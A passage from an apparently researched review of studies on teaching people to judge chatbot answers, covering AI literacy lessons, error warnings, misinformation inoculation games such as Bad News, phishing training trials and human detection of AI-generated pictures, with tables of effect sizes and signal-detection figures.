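|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% | 63% | 50% | 2.5 |
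| 20% | 61% | 74% | 80% | 10 |
| 5% | 63% | 79% | 95% | 47 |
| 1% | 63% | 81% | 99% | About 240 |

As with the invented learners earlier, suspicion does more harm when errors are rarer. The gap between the two groups roughly triples as the error rate falls from 50% to 5%. At 5%, both groups would do much worse than a student who accepted everything.

This counts every mistake as equally bad, which is often unreasonable. The last column also shows how much more harmful accepting a wrong answer would have to be than rejecting a right one for the lesson to help overall. At a 5% error rate, it would have to be 47 times as harmful. That might be true for a question about the dose of a medicine, but it is unlikely for maths homework.

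The students would probably behave differently with a better chatbot. They got no feedback on the puzzles, and if they had learned that nearly all of a better chatbot's answers were right, both groups might have become more accepting. Experiments on how people update their beliefs about AI suggest that this would happen slowly. A better chatbot would also give fewer odd answers like the negative weight, so students might be less suspicious from the start. But they might also catch a smaller share of the errors once errors became rare, just as people searching pictures find a smaller share of the targets when targets are rare.

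Rejecting a right answer also does less harm in ordinary life than it did in the trial. The trial removed ChatGPT's answer from the list after a student rejected it, so anyone who rejected a right answer could no longer solve the puzzle. Someone who doubts a chatbot at home can look the matter up in a few minutes and return to its answer.

The puzzles came from a competition for seventh- and eighth-graders, and a leading 2026 model should solve nearly all puzzles like these. A class that took the same lesson today and used such a model would be near the bottom of the table.

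### Lessons with practice

A longer lesson in France had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils learned how chatbots generate text and why they go wrong, and discussed common faults in chatbots' answers. In small groups, they then predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result and improved the prompt if necessary.

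Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended the workshop used a chatbot to work on six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information that the chatbot needed. Pupils who had attended used 52% of these poor prompts, compared with 67% for the others. For the good prompts, the figures were 74% and 79%, a difference that could be due to chance. After using a poor prompt, pupils who had attended asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately, and their own final answers scored slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

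The workshop seems to have targeted pupils' suspicion better than the Estonian text did. Pupils who attended rejected 15 percentage points more of the poor prompts and only 5 points more of the good ones. If these differences are real and every mistake counts the same, the workshop leads to more right decisions when at least 24% of prompts are poor. By the same measure, the Estonian text would have led to more right decisions only if the chatbot was wrong at least 71% of the time.

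Even the workshop's pattern would therefore do more harm than good if poor prompts were rare enough and rejecting a good one always led to a worse result. But the workshop had taught pupils what to do after rejecting a prompt, and rejecting a good one apparently did them no harm. Those who attended scored no worse when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they used it, while pupils without the workshop scored about 4 points lower.

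The timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed from the start. Clerc and colleagues also had to leave out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. The workshop group had a higher d′ for prompts (0.53 compared with 0.28), but the difference was not significant. Pupils may have become more willing to act on their doubts without getting much better at spotting a poor prompt. Neither the workshop nor the test covered checking facts in outside sources, which is the main advice in most AI literacy courses.

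Li, Liu and colleagues did look at checking in *I would have completely trusted the LLM’s response*. They taught a 2.5-hour lesson on hallucinations during a summer course in 2025 and compared 19 high school students' behaviour just before and just after it. The study had no control group.

Before the lesson, all 19 students agreed that chatbots can produce inaccurate information. But when they answered questions about current events, such as whether Beyoncé's latest tour had come to Chicago, nine accepted a chatbot's answer without checking it. Li and colleagues had provided chatbots trained on older text, and 71% of the chatbots' answers were wrong. After the lesson, only one student accepted an answer unchecked. Most of the others searched the web or used a chatbot that could.

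The improvement was smaller when students had to find ten sources for a debate. Before the lesson, seven students handed in at least one source that did not exist, and four did so afterwards. By then, 18 of the 19 students could explain, at least roughly, why chatbots invent citations. Three of the four who still handed in a nonexistent source had been careful with the current-events questions minutes earlier.

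Li and colleagues suggest that effort explains much of this. Typing a question into a search engine is as easy as typing it into a chatbot, but opening ten links is tedious. Feedback may also have mattered. The class went over the answers to the current-events questions, so students found out that the chatbot had misled them, but nobody told them which of their sources were false. One student switched to Google afterwards because "Last time, LLM lied to me". Being misled in this way is closer to the Berlin students' experience of failure than to watching a demonstration at the front of a class, and it may have influenced students as much as the lesson did.

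The wording of the chatbot's answers also affected whether students checked them. Before the lesson, students checked only three of the 16 answers that the chatbot stated outright, but three of the four that came with a suggestion to verify them. If newer chatbots express doubt when it is warranted, their users may check more without any lesson.

Li and colleagues chose tasks at which chatbots were likely to fail, so almost any increase in suspicion would have looked like progress. They did not measure whether students also became less willing to use correct answers. Part of the lesson will also soon be outdated. One student started choosing models by the date of their latest training data, which matters much less if a chatbot searches the web.

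### Warnings in a sentence or two

Many chatbots display a warning that they can make mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested similar messages in three experiments with 616 people in total. Participants acted as doctors and sorted pictures of tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI system recommended a diagnosis for each of 60 samples. It was wrong on ten of them (17%), always on the same kind of sample. Participants then sorted 25 more samples without the AI.

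In the first experiment, some participants read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read neither. In the other two, the warning said only that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased or wrong. The table compares people who read a warning about errors with people who used the AI without one. Its last two columns cover samples that were about as hard to judge as the ones the AI got wrong:

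| Experiment | Followed wrong advice, warned | Followed wrong advice, not warned | Rejected right advice, warned | Rejected right advice, not warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 29% | 7% | 5% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 30% | 6% | 6% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 35% | 5% | 3% |

In the first two experiments, warnings of a sentence or two reduced over-reliance with little or no rise in under-reliance, a much better result than the Estonian one. But the warning from the second experiment showed no significant effect in the third while the AI was on.

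Vicente and Matute argue that the warning in the third experiment still protected people after the AI was gone. People who had read it then made errors on 15% of the samples that the AI used to get wrong, compared with 24% for those who hadn't read it and 6% for those who had never had the AI's help. Only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the people who had never had the AI's help. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, so this is weak evidence that the warning worked.

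The results also don't show that stating an error rate is better than stating an accuracy rate. People who read "80% correct" followed 20% of the wrong advice. This was between the rates for the other two groups and not significantly different from either in the comparisons that matter most.

In the first experiment, the group with the most accurate beliefs about the AI's error rate also followed wrong advice most often. These participants, who read no figure, estimated the error rate at 22% on average. Those who read that 20% of the AI's advice was wrong guessed 27%, and those who read that 80% was correct guessed 35%. A researcher who measured trust only with a questionnaire would have concluded that the group given no figure was the best calibrated.

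Two earlier studies found benefits from short texts. In *You'd Better Stop!*, Chiang and Yin (2021) studied people who made decisions with help from a machine learning model. People relied on the model more when the data were unlike those it had learned from, which is where such models tend to do worse. A short text warning them about this reduced their over-reliance. Unlike a general warning that AI can make mistakes, the text explained when to be suspicious of the model.

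According to Puppart and Aru, reading a five-minute text about AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance in a study by Morrill and Noetel (2023). Puppart and Aru had hoped for the same result in their own study of 36 students but did not get it. They suggest that the simulated AI systems in earlier experiments may not inspire the same kind of trust as ChatGPT does. With so few students, chance could also explain much of the difference.

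### When a warning is enough

The trials differ in so many ways that any explanation of their results is tentative:

| Trial | What people got | Compared with | Delay before the test | How often the AI was wrong | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | Four-minute text with screenshots of errors | Short description of ChatGPT | None | 50% | Rose |
| Clerc and colleagues | Two-hour workshop with practice | No workshop | Two days | Not fixed, but half the prompts were poor | No clear change in rejection of good prompts |
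| Li and colleagues | 2.5-hour lesson on hallucinations | The same students before the lesson | None | 71% of answers before the lesson | Not measured |
| Vicente and Matute | A warning of a sentence or two | No warning | None | 17% | Little or no change |

The most important factor is probably how well people could judge the answers for themselves. Counting dark and light cells is easy. In the third experiment, people without AI made errors on only 4% of the samples that the AI got wrong. Anyone who became suspicious after reading the warning could check the AI's answer by looking at the picture. The Estonian students had a much harder task. Their lesson gave them reasons to doubt ChatGPT's answer to a puzzle, but most of them could not solve the puzzle themselves to check it.

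If this is right, a general warning would work best on tasks people could have done without help, which is where they need it least. It would work worst on questions they can neither judge for themselves nor easily look up. A researcher could test this by giving the same lesson before a set of easy puzzles and a set of hard ones.

In the third experiment, people who had read the warning still followed the wrong advice about a third of the time, even though the task was easy and they only had to look at the sample. Vicente and Matute also cite an experiment by Vered and colleagues (2023) in which people learned about an AI's limitations and sources of error but still followed its wrong recommendations.

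### People who already know about AI

Years of experience might work better than short lessons, which have mixed effects. Jacobs and colleagues (2021) studied clinicians choosing treatments with recommendations from a machine learning system. Puppart and Aru report that clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment that matched the recommendation as those who said they were extremely familiar with it. But this figure measures agreement, which is not a mistake when the recommendation is good.

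*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries using a national security scenario. People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to avoid it. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew the most. A short course could plausibly move a complete beginner into the group that knows a little, but the survey cannot show that it would, because it compared different people at one time.

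Knowing more about AI may also make people too sure of themselves. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes et al., 2024), 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four points. People with more AI literacy were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. A second study with 452 people had similar results.

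Misjudging the final score is a different mistake from over-reliance, because someone can accept the AI's right answers and reject its wrong ones but still misjudge the score. It becomes a problem when people decide whether to check, because someone who feels sure they spotted the errors has little reason to look again.

Fernandes and colleagues found a correlation, which cannot show that a lesson causes overconfidence, but the trials of lessons suggest how one might. The Estonian students who read the full text felt better informed about how to use ChatGPT wisely than the other group, but their decisions were no better. In the French study, Clerc and colleagues found almost no relationship between pupils' self-reported knowledge and use of AI and their performance on the science problems. Students will therefore probably tell a teacher that a lesson helped even if their decisions haven't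 improved.

*Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, by Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues, offers a more hopeful account of AI literacy. The researchers studied programmers who received coding advice from an AI tool, and expected those with more AI literacy to resist bad advice but still accept good advice later. For example, a tool writing code for a data file it cannot see may guess the column names wrong. A programmer who knows little about AI would tend to blame the tool and ignore its next suggestion too, while one who knows more would realise that the tool lacked information, correct the names and keep using it.

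The results partly fit this account. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, a summary of the study by the vendor OwnYourAI, reports that among 542 US programmers, those with higher AI literacy relied less on the tool's advice, especially when the advice was flawed. They seem to have been better at telling good advice from bad, and also somewhat more cautious in general. But the programmers who knew most about AI may also have been the best programmers, and a good programmer can recognise bad code without understanding language models.

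Learning about AI can make people rely on it more. The research plan for *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* cites an experiment by Pinski and colleagues (2023) in which people who had read about AI handed decisions over to it 14 percentage points more often. The AI generally improved people's results, so the extra reliance was probably sensible, even though a teacher who expected the lesson to make people more cautious would have thought it had failed.

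### What nobody has tested

None of these trials tested people more than two days after the lesson. Schools hope AI literacy will last for years, but nobody knows whether the French pupils still question a chatbot's answers a term later. The unwanted effects might fade too. If suspicion fades faster than knowledge of what to check, a lesson could show better results after six months than on the day it was taught.

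No known trial has separated the error demonstration from the rest of the lesson. The Estonian text combined screenshots of mistakes with an explanation of language models, tips on prompts and advice to verify facts, and any of these could have made students more suspicious. To measure the effect of the screenshots, researchers would have to give one group the same text without them. A third group could see errors as absurd as the Charleston map, which the field experiment with the parenting chatbot suggests would reduce trust the most.

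The error rates were also higher than a good current chatbot's. The lowest was 17%, in the Spanish experiments, where the errors followed a simple pattern that people could learn. At an error rate of 1% or 2%, researchers would need many more questions per person to measure over-reliance. Under-reliance would be much easier to measure because nearly every answer would be right, and the Estonian figures suggest it is the bigger problem.

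No known trial has taught people with one model and then tested them with a better one, which would be the most direct test of whether a lesson goes out of date. Researchers would not have to wait for a new release, because they could use saved answers. Puppart and Aru's students saw only screenshots of ChatGPT's answers during the trial and never used it themselves. Researchers could collect answers to the same questions from a 2023 model and a 2026 model, teach a class using the older model's mistakes, and then show half the class the older model's answers and the other half the newer model's. They could also tell some of the students that the model had changed, to see whether this is enough to make them revise what they learned.

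## What do misinformation inoculation studies show about durable scepticism?

Misinformation researchers have studied a similar kind of lesson, called psychological inoculation, and followed people for up to 13 weeks afterwards, much longer than the AI literacy trials did. But they disagree about whether it makes people more discerning or only more suspicious.

### From McGuire to AI literacy

The American psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s. He thought that beliefs nobody challenges, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal, would be the easiest to overturn. Hearing a weak argument against a belief, and then a rebuttal of that argument, should help people resist a stronger attack later, just as a vaccine containing a weakened virus helps the body fight off the real one.

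A modern inoculation has three parts: a warning that somebody may try to mislead you, a weakened example of how they might do it, and a refutation. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) count a lesson as inoculation only if it includes a weakened example. Some inoculations target a single false claim. Others target a technique that many false claims share, such as emotional manipulation, according to the American Psychological Association's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025).

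An error demonstration gives the example but often omits the refutation, or any method for spotting the next error. The example may also be too weak. According to *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory*, an inoculation must make people feel some threat, meaning they realise somebody could change their mind. Nobody in the Charleston auditorium could have believed that Egypt was called "Sopth", so the map gave them little reason to feel vulnerable. A teacher would come closer to inoculation by warning pupils that chatbots invent sources, showing them a convincing invented study, and then searching for it in front of them.

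*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) applies inoculation theory to AI literacy and argues that learners need to experience AI failures as well as hear about them. It cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, who found that inoculation also protected people against arguments it had not covered. If this were true of AI errors, one good demonstration might protect pupils against many kinds of error. But the paper did not test the theory, which was added as an explanation only during review. In the Berlin experiments, practice with missed alarms did not protect people against wrong diagnoses.

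### A game and a video

The best-known inoculation is *Bad News*, a free browser game that takes about 15 minutes. More than a million people have played it. The player sets up a fake news site and chooses which stories to publish, while meters track followers and credibility, and loses if credibility falls to zero. Each of the six levels teaches a misinformation technique: impersonating people, using emotional language, polarising groups, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling.

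Researchers usually test the game by asking people to rate the reliability of social media posts from 1 to 7 before and after they play. In the first large study, by Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019), about 14,000 players rated the same five posts each time. The researchers had invented three of them using techniques from the game, and the other two reported real events. Ratings of the invented posts fell clearly, while ratings of the real ones hardly changed. In a randomised trial, *Good News about Bad News* (Basol and colleagues, 2020), the game lowered ratings of fake posts by 0.60 standard deviations, slightly above the 0.5 conventionally considered a medium effect.

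The main video inoculations are shorter and take less effort. *Psychological Inoculation Improves Resilience Against Misinformation on Social Media* (2022) tested five videos, on emotional language, incoherence, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. Each video explains one technique and illustrates it with humorous, made-up, non-political examples. Viewers then judge posts that do or don't use the technique. The researchers ran six randomised studies with 6,464 people, and also showed the videos as advertisements on YouTube.

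Viewers get better at recognising the techniques when a researcher asks about them, but they may not look for them at other times. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) found that inoculation against emotional manipulation had only a limited effect on people using a social media feed. *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues) found that inoculation helped people tell true from false only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy. A pupil using a chatbot at home gets no such reminder unless the chatbot provides one.

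### More discerning or more suspicious?

If people rate fake posts lower after a lesson, they may have become better at telling fake posts from true ones, or simply readier to call anything fake. Measuring belief in true posts as well helps, but comparing the two changes can still mislead. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone believes 98% of true posts and 50% of fake ones, then becomes more suspicious without getting any better at telling them apart. The figures might fall to 94% and 31%. Belief in fake posts has dropped by 19 points and belief in true ones by only 4, which looks like better judgement, but d′, a measure of discrimination, is the same as before. Belief in the true posts fell less because they were so convincing that extra suspicion hardly affected it.

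Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five published papers on *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a similar five-minute game about COVID-19. They treated each point on the seven-point scale as a cut-off for believing a post, and compared the shares of true and fake posts that reached it. From these comparisons they calculated a discrimination score, which is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true post above a randomly chosen fake one, counting ties as half. The score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

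Across 17,867 people, the average changes in standard deviations were:

| | Played an inoculation game | Played *Tetris* or nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better discrimination | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| More suspicion of all posts | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.41 (significant) |

The reanalysis gives good evidence that the games made people more suspicious, but it is less conclusive about discrimination. By the usual calculation, the difference of 0.08 is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a gain of about 0.4. The first large study showed a gain, with the discrimination score rising from 0.88 to 0.91. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute this to its two true posts, which reported events so famous that even suspicious people were unlikely to doubt them.

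Inoculation researchers replied with a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 people and included videos as well as games. They found that both helped people tell misinformation from reliable information, and neither made people more suspicious overall. Van der Linden, who helped create *Bad News*, was one of the researchers.

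In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford considers this careful work but notes that all 33 experiments came from one extended research group. If the experiments share a flaw, such as fake posts that are unrealistically easy to recognise, pooling more of them won't remove it.

*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint that pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 people, reached the opposite conclusion. Inoculation and media literacy training did not make people better at telling true information from false, but did make them more likely to call information false. Paying people for correct answers made them better at telling the two apart without making them more suspicious, which suggests that some people could already do better but weren't trying.

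Other evidence for inoculation has also been criticised. A 2023 meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues found that inoculation improved discernment, but Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) raised serious concerns about its methods in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reported better results from a briefing.

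Independent tests matter more here than another pooling of the same data. In *Mixed news about the Bad News Game* (Graham and colleagues, 2023), four teams of Canadian undergraduates repeated an earlier trial but used more true posts. Playing the game lowered belief in true posts as much as in fake ones, or nearly as much.

The strongest result in favour of *Bad News* came from India, where discrimination improved by 0.45 standard deviations among 1,002 people. However, everyone had rated the same set of headlines before the game and a second set afterwards, which may have been easier. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for about half of them. The discrimination score was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it, and suspicion did not change significantly either. The study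 was too small to detect a tiny benefit, but it should have detected one as large as the original.

*Bad News* therefore probably improves people's ability to tell true news from false only slightly, if at all, and often makes them more suspicious. One likely reason is that true news uses some of the same techniques as fake news. Seabrooke and colleagues cite Hart and colleagues (2020), who found that reputable newspapers covered COVID-19 in a highly polarised way. A reader who learns to treat polarising language as a sign of fake news will reject some of this accurate reporting. The game also gives players little practice in recognising true news.

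Feedback seems to help with this. Leder and colleagues had some players rate headlines after the game, then told them whether each rating was right and which technique, if any, the headline used. These players became better at telling real news from misinformation than players without feedback, mainly because they recognised more of the real news. Seabrooke and colleagues list signal-detection results for one comparison of 2,558 players, in which suspicion rose by 0.16 standard deviations with feedback and 0.35 without it. Discrimination improved by only 0.06 with feedback, so the exercise limited suspicion more than it improved discrimination. The researchers collected the two groups' data at different times instead of assigning players at random.

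### Spillover onto true information

Much simpler messages can also reduce belief in true information. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite an experiment by Clayton and colleagues (2020) in which a general warning about misleading content on social media lowered belief in both true and false headlines.

*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested three interventions other than inoculation (fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation) on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two posts on a mock Facebook page, then rated the accuracy of three true claims and two false ones on a four-point scale.

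In the United States, five of the six versions lowered belief in the false claims by 0.14 to 0.37 points, and four lowered belief in the true claims by 0.10 to 0.13 points. Only the fact-checks clearly widened the gap between people's ratings of true and false claims. In Poland, four versions also lowered belief in true claims, and one kind of news coverage made people worse at telling true from false. No version had a significant effect in Hong Kong.

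Of these, tips on spotting fake news were the most similar to an error demonstration, and they did not significantly reduce belief in true claims in any of the countries. Tips on spotting biased news significantly reduced it in both the United States and Poland. Hoes and colleagues had designed the bias tips to cause less general scepticism than the fake news tips, so teachers can't rely on a lesson's design to prevent this side effect and would have to test the lesson with true items.

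### The mix of true and false

The tests themselves may cause some of the suspicion. Most of the *Bad News* studies used more fake posts than true ones, and the Indian study used six fake headlines and two true ones in each test. People may notice during the first test that most of the posts are fake, and so become stricter in the second. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham raise this possibility, but it can't explain all of the suspicion, because the *Go Viral!* study used equal numbers of true and fake posts and still found more suspicion after the game.

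Greater suspicion also raises scores on a test made up mostly of fake posts. The invented person's belief fell from 98% to 94% for true posts and from 50% to 31% for fake ones. On a test with six fake posts and two true ones, that change would raise their score from 62% to 75%. In a feed where 5% of posts are fake, it would lower their share of correct judgements from 96% to 93%. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the extra suspicion helps only when more than about 17% of posts are fake.

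Most people see little fake news. Allen and colleagues (2020) estimated that it made up about 0.15% of Americans' daily media diet. Hoes and colleagues conclude that the harm from even a small rise in general scepticism could outweigh the benefit of reducing false beliefs. This depends on the stakes, since believing one dangerous health claim may be worse than doubting dozens of true stories. But doubting a true story can also be dangerous, for example if it reports that a vaccine works.

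### How quickly the effects fade

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people that tested how long inoculation lasts.

In the first, some people read a text that prepared them for misinformation about climate science. They then saw a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about whether humans are causing global warming. Among people who hadn't read the text, the petition lowered the estimate of how many scientists agree from 84% to 80%. Those who had just read the text raised their estimate from 85% to 92%. Other participants saw the petition about a week or a month after the text, and some of them reread the text after about a week as a booster.

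The second experiment used *Bad News* and measured how far people's ratings of misleading posts fell. The table shows the size of each effect in standard deviations:

| | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about climate science | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| *Bad News* | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | No significant effect | No significant effect |

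The booster seemed to help readers of the text, although those who received it did not differ significantly from people who had read the text only once. Playing a new version of *Bad News* as a booster had no significant effect a month after the first game. In the other three experiments, which tested a video about emotional language, the video's effect could also last a month.

People's memory of an inoculation was a better predictor of how long it worked than their motivation to resist misinformation. Rereading the text improved their memory of it but not their motivation.

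Repeated testing also seems to prolong the effect. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* reports that the effects of *Bad News* can last up to 13 weeks with regular reminders. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the original data and concluded that the lasting effect was suspicion, and that without repeated testing it was gone after nine weeks. The good and bad effects that Hoes and colleagues found in the United States disappeared within a week. However, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* reports that discrimination did improve after three to four weeks, and that people were also more suspicious by then.

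If the effects of error demonstrations fade like this, a single one is unlikely to keep pupils suspicious of AI for years. But a simple belief may outlast a skill. The climate text mainly taught people that scientists agree, and it still had some effect after a month. The game taught six techniques, and its effect was no longer clear after nine days. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found a similar split, as its title indicates. The climate text and the game differed in many other ways, so this is only a guess. If it is right, pupils could forget how to check a citation and still remember that AI can't spell "Egypt", which is the part of the lesson most likely to be out of date. Repeating the map demonstration every September would also act as a booster for their suspicion.

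### From headlines to chatbot answers

Technique-based inoculation depends on misleading posts looking different from honest ones. Someone spreading a false story has reason to make it frightening or divisive, and readers can learn to notice that. A chatbot's wrong answers usually have the same calm tone as its right ones, so a lesson modelled on *Bad News* would probably improve people's ability to tell accurate from inaccurate claims even less for chatbot answers than for news. Suspicion would carry over more easily, because people can doubt everything a chatbot tells them without recognising any sign of error.

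People also bring more knowledge to headlines than to chatbot answers, since they often ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer. Seabrooke and colleagues cite an experiment in which untrained people told true headlines from fake ones better than chance, although they mostly said they were guessing or using intuition. But people also judge news partly by whether it suits their own views. In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) treat this influence as separate from general suspicion and the ability to tell true news from false. It should matter less when the question is about car seats or chemistry.

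The studies also measured what people believed, but few measured whether they checked claims. Someone who doubts a headline can scroll past it and lose little, but someone who doubts a chatbot's answer still needs an answer. A lesson that made people equally suspicious of both could therefore do more good with chatbots than with headlines if it led people to check, but more harm if it led them to guess.

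Errors are also far more common in chatbot answers, even to short factual questions, than fake stories are in most people's news. In the invented example, extra suspicion did more good than harm when more than 17% of items were false. Chatbots still exceed that error rate on some tasks, so general suspicion is easier to defend for those tasks than for news, though it becomes harder to defend as models improve.

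## What happened to advice based on visible signs when the signs disappeared?

The garbled map may teach learners to spot AI errors by a visible sign that disappears as models improve. Nobody has followed chatbot users through such a change, but the signs behind two other kinds of advice have already disappeared. Security trainers taught people to look for bad spelling in scam emails, and media literacy teachers taught them to look for odd hands and teeth in AI-generated pictures.

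Such advice can be right at first and go out of date later. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of the pictures someone wonders about are fake, and that hands look malformed in 1% of real pictures because of blur or an odd angle:

| Share of fakes with malformed hands | Chance of a fake if the hands look wrong | Chance of a fake if the hands look right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 5% |
| 20% | 83% | 17% |
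| 2% | 33% | 20% |

Normal hands were good evidence that a picture was real when most fakes had malformed ones. Once hardly any fakes do, normal hands are no evidence, and the chance of a fake is back to 20%. Malformed hands remain useful evidence of a fake for longer, so the main danger is that people keep trusting pictures with normal hands.

### Spelling mistakes in phishing emails

Phishing messages imitate a trusted sender to get people to click a harmful link or give away a password. Banks and employers long advised people to look for bad spelling and odd grammar, which were common in mass-produced scams. Cormac Herley, a Microsoft researcher, argued in 2012 that some scammers benefited from implausible messages, because only the most credulous people replied. Careful scammers could always avoid such mistakes, and language models now let careless ones avoid them too. Britain's National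 Cyber Security Centre warned in January 2024 that generative AI could write phishing messages without the errors that often gave them away.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) compared phishing emails tailored to each recipient with ordinary phishing emails. Among recipients, 54% clicked the link in tailored emails written entirely by AI, 54% in those written by human experts, and 12% in the ordinary emails. With 101 people in four groups, the true rates for AI and experts could easily differ by 20 points. The ordinary emails also lacked personalisation, so the experiment cannot show how much good grammar contributed.

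*Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), a pilot study with 25 people, compared phishing text messages written by GPT-4 with ones written by students. Participants said they would click on 28% of the GPT-4 messages and 21% of the student messages, a difference that could be due to chance. They could not tell which messages came from AI, although a computer analysis of the wording distinguished them.

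Training does not seem to help much with convincing messages. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian et al.) analysed an eight-month trial in 2023 with 19,789 employees of a Californian hospital system. Each month, the employer sent everyone a simulated phishing email. Employees who clicked the link saw either an error page or one of four kinds of training, depending on their group. One kind showed them the email that had just fooled them, with its warning signs in red. This resembles an error demonstration, except that the employees had made the mistake themselves.

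Across the ten emails in the trial, an average of 13.8% of the untrained group clicked, compared with about 12% of each training group. Marking the warning signs in red worked no better than general tips. Click rates depended far more on the email than on training. Fewer than 2% of employees clicked on a fake message about their Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about vacation policy, and training barely changed that figure.

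More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees finished only 24% of them. Employees who finished an interactive exercise were later about 19% less likely to click on fake emails than those who started one without finishing, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The trial counted only these clicks, so it could not detect whether training made employees ignore genuine messages from their managers.

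Training may have done harm in an earlier trial at another company. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) followed about 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that those who received training fell for later simulations more often than those who did not, possibly because they misread the training page as a sign that the company had protected them from a real attack. The same research group's *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) again identified training as a possible source of overconfidence. According to Ho and colleagues, training in that study reduced clicks slightly, but no more than an email warning of consequences for people who failed again. The reminder may therefore have mattered more than the training content.

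These trials show that training based on warning signs has had little effect on what employees click. None of them tested the spelling advice separately, so they don't show whether people who look for spelling mistakes are more easily fooled by a well-written email.

### Pictures without obvious flaws

In 2018, researchers at the University at Albany noticed that people in deepfakes, which are AI-made videos of real people, hardly blinked. The software had learned mostly from photographs of people with their eyes open. Deepfakes that blinked appeared soon after the researchers published their finding. Hands and lettering took longer to improve, but by 2025 neither was a reliable sign of AI-made content.

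How well people do without these signs depends on the pictures:

| Study | Pictures | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* | Portraits from July 2025 | 85% |
| Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?* | Photographs of damaged goods, receipts and similar evidence | 65% |
| Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* | Difficult cases made with Midjourney | 54% |

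About half of the pictures in the first two studies were real, so guessing would have scored 50%. Kim and Kim's 1,664 participants were volunteers who mostly found the test through social media, and their accuracy fell steeply with age. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reanalysed almost the same data in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* and found that accuracy was 88% for people in their twenties and 66% for people in their sixties.

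The choice of image generator made an even larger difference. Tan and colleagues' 136 participants recognised 93% of the fakes from Qwen-Image-Plus but only 48.5% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. They called only 36% of the real photographs fake, so they had some ability to tell the Gemini fakes from real photographs. These rates give a d′ of about 0.3 for the Gemini fakes, compared with 1.8 for the Qwen ones. The researchers' description of the 48.5% figure as no better than chance is therefore slightly too pessimistic.

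### Training people to find flaws

Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, had 184 people judge 32 faces, half of them real. Halfway through, 95 of them learned to examine each part of a face and look for flaws such as unnaturally smooth skin or glasses that melted into the hair. The others took a break. The table gives average rates, with d′ and c calculated from them:

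| | AI faces recognised | Real faces called fake | d′ | c |
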